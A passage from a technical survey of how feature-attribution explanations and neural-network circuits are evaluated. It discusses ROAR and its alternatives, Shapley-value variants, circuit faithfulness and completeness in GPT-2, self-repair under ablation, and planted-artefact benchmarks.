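Lower is better in both columns. The ordinary ablation test picks the correct explanation and ROAR picks the wrong one.

Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant features could hide an effect. They recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. Here, that would reveal the redundancy but not which feature the model had used, because accuracy falls to 50% with either ranking once both features are removed.

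They also note that if a model ignores some features, the scores need to be recomputed after each round of retraining. They considered this unnecessary for deep networks, and too much computation at their scale. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, do recompute the scores. They mask some words, retrain, explain the new model, and mask more words. Suppose the lender's data had ten features, of which only x₁ and x₂ were useful. A correct method would remove x₁, find that the new model relies on x₂, and remove that too. Two random removals would leave at least one useful feature 98% of the time, so the correct method would now clearly beat chance. However, the final score describes a series of models, when only the original needed explaining. Across eight datasets and two kinds of language model, the study found that the faithfulness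 of four explanation methods depended on both the model and the task.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) still recomputes the scores but avoids retraining by using a model that has already learned to handle masked text.

Retraining also changes what counts as a right answer, and an artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues built to support ROAR illustrates this. Each example has 16 features,

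x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label is positive when z is above zero. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal z, but all 16 contain the shared noise η. The worst possible ranking, in their view, puts the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing those 12 soon damaged a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held up until they had all gone, and Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

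But the original linear model could use the 12 features to subtract the shared noise. For example, if x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, the best formula for z is x₁ − x₂, which requires x₂ even though x₂ alone doesn't predict the label. The ordinary test correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features, but ROAR also correctly showed that a new model could manage without them by comparing the four remaining features with one another.

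### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for Shapley values. Interventional values fill in a missing feature by averaging over everyone, while observational values average only over people who match on the known features. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both 1 for half of the applicants and both 0 for the rest. For an applicant with two 1s, the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the observational values are 0.25 each, because learning either feature reveals the other.

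Researchers trained a linear model to predict deaths from four health measurements, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some importance. That would be wrong as a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted features as substitutes for a forbidden one.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and give an example for each side. For a loan model, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. For a cancer dataset, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result was bound to come out this way, because in a linear model the interventional value

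φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

is exactly the change from setting feature i to its average μᵢ. The gene result is more informative, since the simulated biology provided an answer from outside the model.

Not everyone agrees that both kinds of value are useful. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational ones for managing risk, because interventions can test combinations of features that never occur.

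ROAR measures how well a new model can predict the label from whatever remains after features are removed, so it evaluates explanations against the data rather than the original model. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes to study, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused a loan needs an answer about that model.

### The shape of the gap

Even as a measure of information in the data, ROAR has a flaw. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a grey patch. The retrained model can still classify the picture using the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

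Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, identified this leak. Write C for the class, M for the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ for the altered image. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They split up what the altered image reveals about the class:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third corrects for the second, but it is zero whenever the mask is visible in the altered image, as it nearly always is when the removed pixels are filled with a constant value.

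The effect is large. In the final version of the study, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), a network trained only on masks classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

Rong and colleagues make the gaps hard to spot by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each side neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. With the constant fill, removing the most important pixels first gave a ranking of eight methods that was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first (a correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference, and rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. They therefore dropped retraining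 and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

This is good evidence that mask shape had distorted the earlier rankings, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right. Filling a gap from its neighbours has the same drawback as in-painting, and two tests can agree because they share a bias. When features interact, removal from the top and removal from the bottom can also disagree for good reason, as they did for 6abc + 3d. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

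Masks can also distort the score without revealing the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. With half of each image removed, retrained accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Neither mask depended on the model. A solid block removes more information because scattered pixels can be inferred from the neighbours that remain.

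They then blurred the maps from existing explanation methods. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the gains were small. This casts doubt on ROAR's high rankings as well as its low ones. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' large advantage may come from the shape of their masks.

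### What negative scores leave behind

Cai and colleagues instead attribute gradient methods' poor ROAR results to features with negative scores. These features count against the predicted class, so they rank last and stay in the data, even though they can be very informative.

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of duck, swan and dog photographs. Water appears in 90% of the duck photographs, 30% of the swan photographs and none of the dog photographs. Water is mainly evidence for a duck, so an explanation may give it a positive score in duck photographs and a negative one in swan photographs. ROAR would then delete the water from the duck photographs and leave it in the swan photographs. This would raise the chance that a photograph with water shows a swan from 25% to 100%, and the retrained model could learn the new rule that water indicates a swan.

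Cai and colleagues present a proof that such features always become more informative about the class where they survive. The proof in the extended version of their paper relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, and the result isn't general. Information does leak, but how much depends on the data. If water appeared in every duck photograph and 5% of the swan photographs, the information it gives about swans would fall from 0.17 to 0.03 bits, mainly because its absence would no longer rule out ducks.

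A feature can even get a negative score while supporting the right class. Suppose the logits for duck and swan are equal, and a curved neck adds 1 to the swan logit and 2 to the duck logit. The probability that the bird is a swan rather than a duck falls from 0.50 to 0.27. An explanation of the probability should therefore give the neck a negative score, even though the neck raises the swan logit.

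An earlier result supports this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, so that large negative scores went to the top, the basic gradient methods became slightly better than random.

### Keep and retrain

Cai and colleagues recommend reversing the test. KEAR, or "keep and retrain", keeps the top-ranked features, removes the rest, and trains a new model, so higher accuracy now indicates a better explanation. KAFT saves time by fine-tuning the original model instead. KAFT-C fine-tunes only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a class. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the passes through it, KAFT-C runs about 100 times faster than KEAR.

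They tried these tests on three image datasets with a different network for each, removing 90% of the pixels and averaging over five runs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for handwritten digits:

| Ranking | ROAR (lower is better) | KEAR (higher is better) | KAFT-C (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 32.9 |
| Plain gradients | 88.9 | 94.4 | 59.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 74.2 |
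| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |

Integrated Gradients came last on ROAR and first on the other two tests. It also came first on KEAR for the other datasets, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over SmoothGrad (83.9 to 83.5) was smaller than the variation between runs.

Hooker and colleagues had tried the same reversal and dismissed it as "a poor discriminator between estimators", but their figures do show differences. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients reached 70.38% accuracy, against 63.60% for random pixels, while VarGrad, which did best on ROAR, reached only 53.38%. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which made ROAR look more discriminating than it was.

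Negative scores may be only part of the reason for the reversal. In the table, the digits remained easy to classify whether Integrated Gradients' top pixels were removed or kept. A mask that reveals the class would produce the same pattern, because it raises accuracy in both tests. Higher accuracy counts against a method on ROAR and in its favour on KEAR. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes an extreme case, in which an explanation removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. This explanation would get a perfect score on a keep-and-retrain test, even though its choice of pixels has nothing to do with importance. Testing the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of the masks from that of negative scores.

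KEAR doesn't solve the lender's problem either. A retrained model can reach 90% with x₁ and 95% with x₂, so the wrong explanation again scores higher. KAFT-C can do better because it freezes most of the original network. If the frozen layers ignore x₂, fine-tuning the final layer can't make the model use it, and the correct explanation scores higher. But if the frozen layers represent x₂ and only the original final layer ignored it, fine-tuning can make the model use it.

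### When the expected winner lost

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined two tests by subtracting one accuracy curve from another. The first curve comes from KAFT-C. The second, which they subtracted, comes from a version that removes the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, and fine-tunes the final layer. A larger area between the curves is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
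| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected Gradients averages over many baselines, and the smoothed method adds noise along the path from baseline to input. On SwinT, a transformer, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 21.50 to 3.31, and its curves were almost the same as those for random rankings.

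Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. One is saturation: the output may barely change along most of the path, so most of the gradients that the method adds up carry little information. The similar result for gradient times input, which uses a single point, fits this explanation. The other is that interactions cancel. Their example is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)²

with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between them, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The gradients are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂), which are zero all the way along, so both features score zero. Yet replacing either feature alone with 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

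They propose averaging over several paths and say this is why the smoothed method succeeded. But averaging fails in their own example. When each feature is 0 or 1, the function is exclusive-or, so the scores from the two orders of changing the features cancel, just as they do in the Shapley values. Adding noise to the straight path doesn't help either, because the gradients are linear and the noise averages out. To show that both features matter, a method would have to average the absolute values of the scores or report the interaction. Smoothing clearly helped on SwinT, but this example can't explain why.

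### Is the validation circular?

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it has a baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it reduces noise. The KEAR family produced this order but ROAR didn't, which they treat as evidence for the KEAR family. When SmoothGrad then beat Integrated Gradients on SwinT by 14.43 to 3.31, they looked for the fault in Integrated Gradients rather than in the test.

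If agreement supports the test and disagreement only counts against the explanation method, no result can count against the test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on ROAR, but concluded that satisfying theoretical axioms isn't enough to make a method good, so the field needs benchmarks.

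The expected order is also a weak standard. Cai and colleagues favour Integrated Gradients partly because its baseline is the value that the test uses for removed pixels. That match gives it an advantage in the test whether or not it describes the network better. They support their diagnosis of SwinT with images in which the method highlights regions that look uninformative, but this judges explanations by their plausibility, a standard they reject.

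Their argument isn't entirely circular. If their account of negative scores is right, ranking by size alone should make ROAR's removals more damaging, whichever method is best, and squaring the scores does have this effect. This is a reason to distrust ROAR's results on signed scores, but it doesn't yet show that KEAR's can be trusted. A fairer test would use a model whose workings the tester already knows. The lender's model is one example, and although it has only two features, both ROAR and KEAR select the wrong explanation for it.

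## Do ablations inside the network miss interactions too?

Researchers also ablate a network's internal parts to explain how it works. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the heads that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

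Researchers usually test such a circuit by ablating the other 118 heads and checking whether the model still gives "Mary" the higher probability. The input stays intact, with no grey patches or missing words. But heads can interact just as features can. If two heads do the same job, ablating only one can make it look unimportant, as with income and a guarantor in the lender example.

### How to test a circuit

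An ablated head still has to pass something on to the later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zero, which is an arbitrary value because nothing in training makes it neutral.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different input, such as a sentence with other names.

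Two scores then summarise the result. Write m(C) for the model's average performance when only the circuit C is left intact, m(M) for the whole model, m(M without C) for the model with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. Performance is usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define

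Circuit faithfulness = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

Completeness = [ m(M without C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Arora and colleagues came close to both scores with about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on the task of choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

These are close relatives of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the scores for selected words. If we apply those two scores to components instead of words, then

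Circuit faithfulness = 1 − sufficiency / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

Completeness = 1 − comprehensiveness / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

So high comprehensiveness corresponds to low completeness, despite the names. "Faithfulness" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since it refers to a single score. A more important difference is that components feed into one another. Ablating an early head changes the inputs to later heads, so the heads that the test keeps may receive inputs they have never received before.

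In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They made many circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of known ones, and checked whether the circuit that better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts also got the better faithfulness score. On one task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. This comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure behaviour on the new prompts. But even when both measurements used resampling, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs among circuits found by four automatic search methods. Some of these reversals arise because the score compares whole output distributions, while the behavioural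 check covers only the answers.

A circuit can also be faithful without being complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built circuits for 16 story prompts. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less on only 11 prompts. On some prompts much of the probability remained, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

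### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Redundant pathways are hard to find because of the direction in which most searches work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two directions. Noising runs the model on the original "clean" sentence and replaces one component's output with its value from an altered "corrupted" sentence. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted sentence and restores one component's output to its clean value. Noising is like the first step of a deletion test, and denoising is like the first step of an insertion test.

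Their toy circuit has two heads that feed one unit. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version, and a corrupted head outputs 0. The unit receives the sum x and applies one of three rules:

| Gate | Rule | Both heads | One head | Neither | Fall when one is corrupted | Rise when one is restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
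| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

As with input features, corrupting one branch of an OR changes nothing while the other still works, and restoring one branch of an AND changes nothing while the other is missing. In an ADDER, each head has the same effect either way. The fall in output from corrupting one branch, minus the rise from restoring one, is the second difference, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER.

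Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss OR branches. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients while all the others stay intact, and in the toy OR it finds neither branch. ACDC tests connections one after another and permanently removes those that seem not to matter, so it drops the first branch it tries and then has to keep the second. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. It also keeps one branch, which depends on its random starting values. A circuit with one OR branch still gets a perfect faithfulness score, and the missing branch shows up only in the completeness score.

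Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the connections they find. They assign a connection to an AND if only noising finds it, to an OR if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER if both do. This works only if the two searches return lists of about equal length. If the noising list is much longer, it will include weak ADDER connections that the denoising list leaves out, and these will look like ANDs. The three types also don't cover every interaction. In an exclusive-or, changing one input flips the output in both searches, so the method would label both connections ADDER.

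They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks (the Mary-and-John sentences, the war dates, and grammatical agreement) and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Ablating a circuit from the combined search damaged the model's performance more than ablating a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected from the toy example. Repeated runs of the combined search also produced more similar circuits. On the Mary-and-John task, two EdgePruning circuits of 1,000 connections differed on about 90 fewer connections, on average, with the combined search. Part of that reduction may come from the combined version of EdgePruning averaging two sets of learned values, since averaging by itself reduces random variation.

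To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The single-removal results are weak evidence, because the method had already used the effects of single removals to sort the connections. More persuasively, the OR connections into a component nearly always came from heads with the same known function, while AND connections came from heads with different functions.

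The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show the combined circuits are better. But this result follows from their own argument. A circuit needs only one OR branch to be perfectly faithful, so finding the second can't raise its faithfulness score.

### How large the interactions are in GPT-2

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) measures the gap between noising and denoising for every head. It treats the head as one feature and everything that bypasses it as the other, and proves that the gap equals the second difference. Name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Restoring it raises the preference for the right name by 2.58, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the preference by only 0.29. By contrast, corrupting the heads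 that detect the repeated name has a clear effect, and restoring them has almost none.

The two rankings of heads can therefore disagree badly. On the Mary-and-John task, with corrupted sentences in which no name repeats, their correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. On a grammar task where the clean and corrupted sentences differed by one word, the correlation was 0.996. Smaller changes to the sentence make the effects closer to additive, so a researcher can make the interactions look negligible by choosing very similar sentences.

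Interactions also distort the scores for whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. Put into the formulas above, these figures give

Circuit faithfulness = (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61

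Completeness = (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68 = −0.29

Completeness is negative because the other 118 heads help when the circuit is present but push towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

### Self-repair

A network can also respond to an ablation through self-repair, in which later components change their output so that part of the behaviour survives. This differs from an OR gate, where both branches are already active before the ablation. Wang and colleagues saw self-repair in GPT-2 small, where ablating the name mover heads led other heads, which they called backup name movers, to supply the name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported something similar when language models recall facts, and warned that ranking components by the total effect of ablating them misdescribes how the intact network works. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then found self-repair in many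 later-layer heads across model sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

Backup heads can hide much of an ablation's effect. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup with no effect in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant component on any score that examines the intact model one component at a time. So they measure each component twice, with and without a primary set S that the researcher chooses. Write z for the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever is ablated. The score of component u is

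growth(u) = E( z_S − z_{S and u} ) − E( z − z_u )

where E is the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over inputs, so a shift that moves every logit equally counts as zero. A dormant backup has a small second term and a large first one. An irrelevant component has two small terms, and subtracting removes the credit that a component would get for being important all along.

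With the three name movers as the primary set, the method ranked the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup had a 94.1% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. The best attribution score from the intact model reached 0.665, and effects measured only after the ablation reached 0.758. The gain depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the average ROC-AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

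The test does favour the method, because Wang and colleagues found those eight heads by nearly the same procedure, ablating the name movers and seeing which other heads then mattered. The labels are also imperfect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working.

A second experiment doesn't rely on the labels. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the method's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the ablation. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads. Adding the top eight to the circuit also made it respond more like the full model when the name movers were ablated, cutting the gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

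The evidence from other heads and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on other sets of heads, the growth score agreed with a direct measure of repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. On eight other language models, choosing heads for a circuit by growth score worked better than choosing random heads every time, but better than taking the next heads of the same type in only five.

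### Is anything taking over?

Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the output and a later neuron subtracts a quarter of what the first one adds, so the output is 3. Ablating the first neuron lowers the output to 0, a fall of 3 instead of 4, because the later neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The later neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though the change in its contribution looks like partial repair.

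Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. An ordinary ablation can't settle the matter, because it compares only two points. They vary the strength of the intervention instead, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false. If a neuron's value is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v amounts to a dose of

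λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

On this scale, the standard ablations have no fixed strength. If a neuron is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5, which is stronger than swapping in the value for the false statement. Setting it to a dataset average of 3 is a dose of 0. For another pair with values of 5 and 4, that same average is a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues found this spread in GPT-2 small too. Mean ablation of two name movers gave a dose close to 0 for the typical sentence pair, but for one of the name movers, 40% of pairs had doses outside the range from −1 to 1.

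Their main experiment used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to label statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a chosen dose. Then, with the dose in place, they swapped one later component's value for its value on the partner statement, under the mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the model's preference for the right answer is that component's contribution, E. A component that waits for a failure should have a flat E until the core's signal is weak and then a jump. They found something close to a straight line:

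E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, and 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 the slope was negative, so the component supported the right answer more, or opposed it less, as the core's signal weakened. They call these components counterweights. The other 16 passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though a gentle curve might fit as well, and the lines stop predicting the results at doses beyond −1. They chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the 52 to 16 split may not hold for other components.

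They repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John circuit, varying two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which normally suppresses the right name, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the steepest backup head had −0.13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same imbalance in a different way. Ablating the name movers changed the effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to +0.27, but changed the effect of head 10.2, a backup, only from 0.05 to 0.31.

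Much of the apparent repair in this circuit therefore seems to come from a suppressor that has less to suppress. Neither study gives a percentage, and the effects of separate heads needn't add up. Some of the repair is compensation in the ordinary sense, even if it happens gradually, because head 10.2 helps a little in the intact model and helps more after the loss. A negative slope is consistent with both a suppressor that suppresses less and a head that helps more. The freezing experiment can't separate them either, because a suppressor frozen at its original output would go on suppressing and lower the score, just as freezing a compensating head would.

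Under either account, someone testing a circuit faces the same practical problem. The drop after an ablation is the component's own contribution plus the reaction of everything downstream, and the size of that reaction depends on how strong the ablation is, which the researcher usually didn't choose.

### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that checks both which parts belong to a circuit and what those parts are supposed to mean. Performance must not drop when a component's value is swapped for one that is equivalent under the explanation, or when the value of a supposedly irrelevant component is replaced with one from any other input. For example, if someone claims that a neuron only records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, swapping its values between any two double-quoted strings must not hurt performance.

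Mean ablation is a weaker form of the second condition because it tests only one replacement value instead of the whole range. Suppose a component is irrelevant according to an explanation, but it adds 0 or 2 to the output, equally often. Replacing it with its mean of 1 always gives an error of 1. Replacing it with a random draw gives an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 2.

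Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, defend mean ablation anyway. They trained small models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, for closing a string with the right quotation mark, has only 12 components and 9 connections. They answer three objections:

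- Mean ablation can put the network in an unnatural state. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help.
- It can have unpredictable effects. They expect these to add noise and make circuits look worse on average, so the scores are unlikely to flatter the method.
- It removes variation that the model may need. To guard against this, they also ablate the circuit alone and confirm that performance collapses.

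They add that mean ablation can detect parts of a circuit that swapping values between paired prompts can't. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name, whereas mean ablation does.

The last argument is convincing, and ablating the circuit alone guards well against overlooking OR branches, because a second working branch would have kept performance up. The reply about unnatural states is weaker. It may hold for a circuit chosen in advance, but Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that performs well under mean ablation, and such a search can select parts that happen to work well with the average values. Zhang and McMillan's image masks exploited unnatural inputs in much the same way. Geng and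 colleagues found that on the Mary-and-John task, mean ablation ranked the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher in 24.7% of pairs, compared with 6.1% for resampling, although their check again gives resampling an advantage.

Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in a circuit will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing. Their circuits meet its first condition on only some tasks, and in early tests the second condition was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

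### The cost of testing combinations

The direct way to find every interaction is to ablate every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations in all. Wang and colleagues originally defined a circuit as complete if it and the full model behave alike after the same heads are ablated from both, whichever of the circuit's heads those are. Checking this for a circuit of 26 heads takes about 67 million comparisons. Later researchers mostly replaced this test with the single ablation in the formula above.

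Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the problem entirely. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding a smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour alone is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The same is true of finding every neuron the behaviour needs. Both results hold even for very simple neurons with few connections. They concern the worst case, so particular networks may be easier.

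Practical methods therefore test a small selection. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a greedy procedure that keeps removing components the circuit can work without until no single remaining one can be removed. A smaller circuit may still exist, and the procedure keeps only the branch of each OR gate that it tests last. Co-ablation needs just two measurements per candidate and two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads in GPT-2 small, and it captures interactions of every order between each candidate and the primary set. It doesn't measure interactions with other sets, so the researcher has to know which heads to remove first. Wang and colleagues knew because they had already worked out by hand what each group of heads did for one kind of sentence.

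## Do known answers and randomisation checks test explanations better?

The lender's formula shows which features the model uses, so it was easy to see that ROAR had picked the wrong explanation. In more realistic settings, researchers can create a known answer by planting a feature that a model has to use, or by setting a network's weights by hand, and then compare an explanation with that answer. A second alternative to ablation, which needs no known answer, is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes.

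### Planting a feature the model has to use

Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Timestamped X-rays show cancer more often, so a model may learn to rely on the timestamp. But adding a timestamp to a dataset doesn't prove that a model uses it, since the medical signs may be enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the other evidence first:

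1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, no model can now expect an accuracy above r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, from the original images.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to the images that now have a positive label.
3. Train a model. If its accuracy is well above the limit, it must be using the artefact.

With r = 0.5 the labels are random, as in Zhou and Shah's test of searched rankings. A correct explanation should then give nearly all the credit to the area where the artefact can appear. This also applies to images without the artefact, because its absence is evidence for the other class. The score is

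Attribution share = Σ |φᵢ| over the pixels in that area / Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, each on data containing one of five artefacts: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. They scored explanations only for the 70% of networks that reached test accuracy above 95%.

None of the five attribution methods consistently gave nearly all the credit to the artefact's area. SHAP did best, giving the area an average of 69% of the credit when it covered 40% of the image. A random map would average 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in larger type, although people most need explanations to find the artefacts that are hard to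 see.

Attention weights did worse in a similar test on beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues labelled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in those labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model's accuracy was over 97%, so it must have been using the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

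A share below 100% isn't always an error, though. High accuracy limits how often other pixels can change the model's decision, but they may still change its confidence. Suppose the logit is 10w + 2g, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without one, and g runs from −1 to 1 depending on how green the image is. The watermark always decides the class. But for a watermarked image with g = 1, the correct scores against a baseline of zero are 10 for the watermark and 2 for greenness, so the watermark's share is 83%.

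### A benchmark with the wrong answer

Random relabelling avoids a mistake in an earlier benchmark. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Their model did well on backgrounds alone, so they took the background to be the correct explanation.

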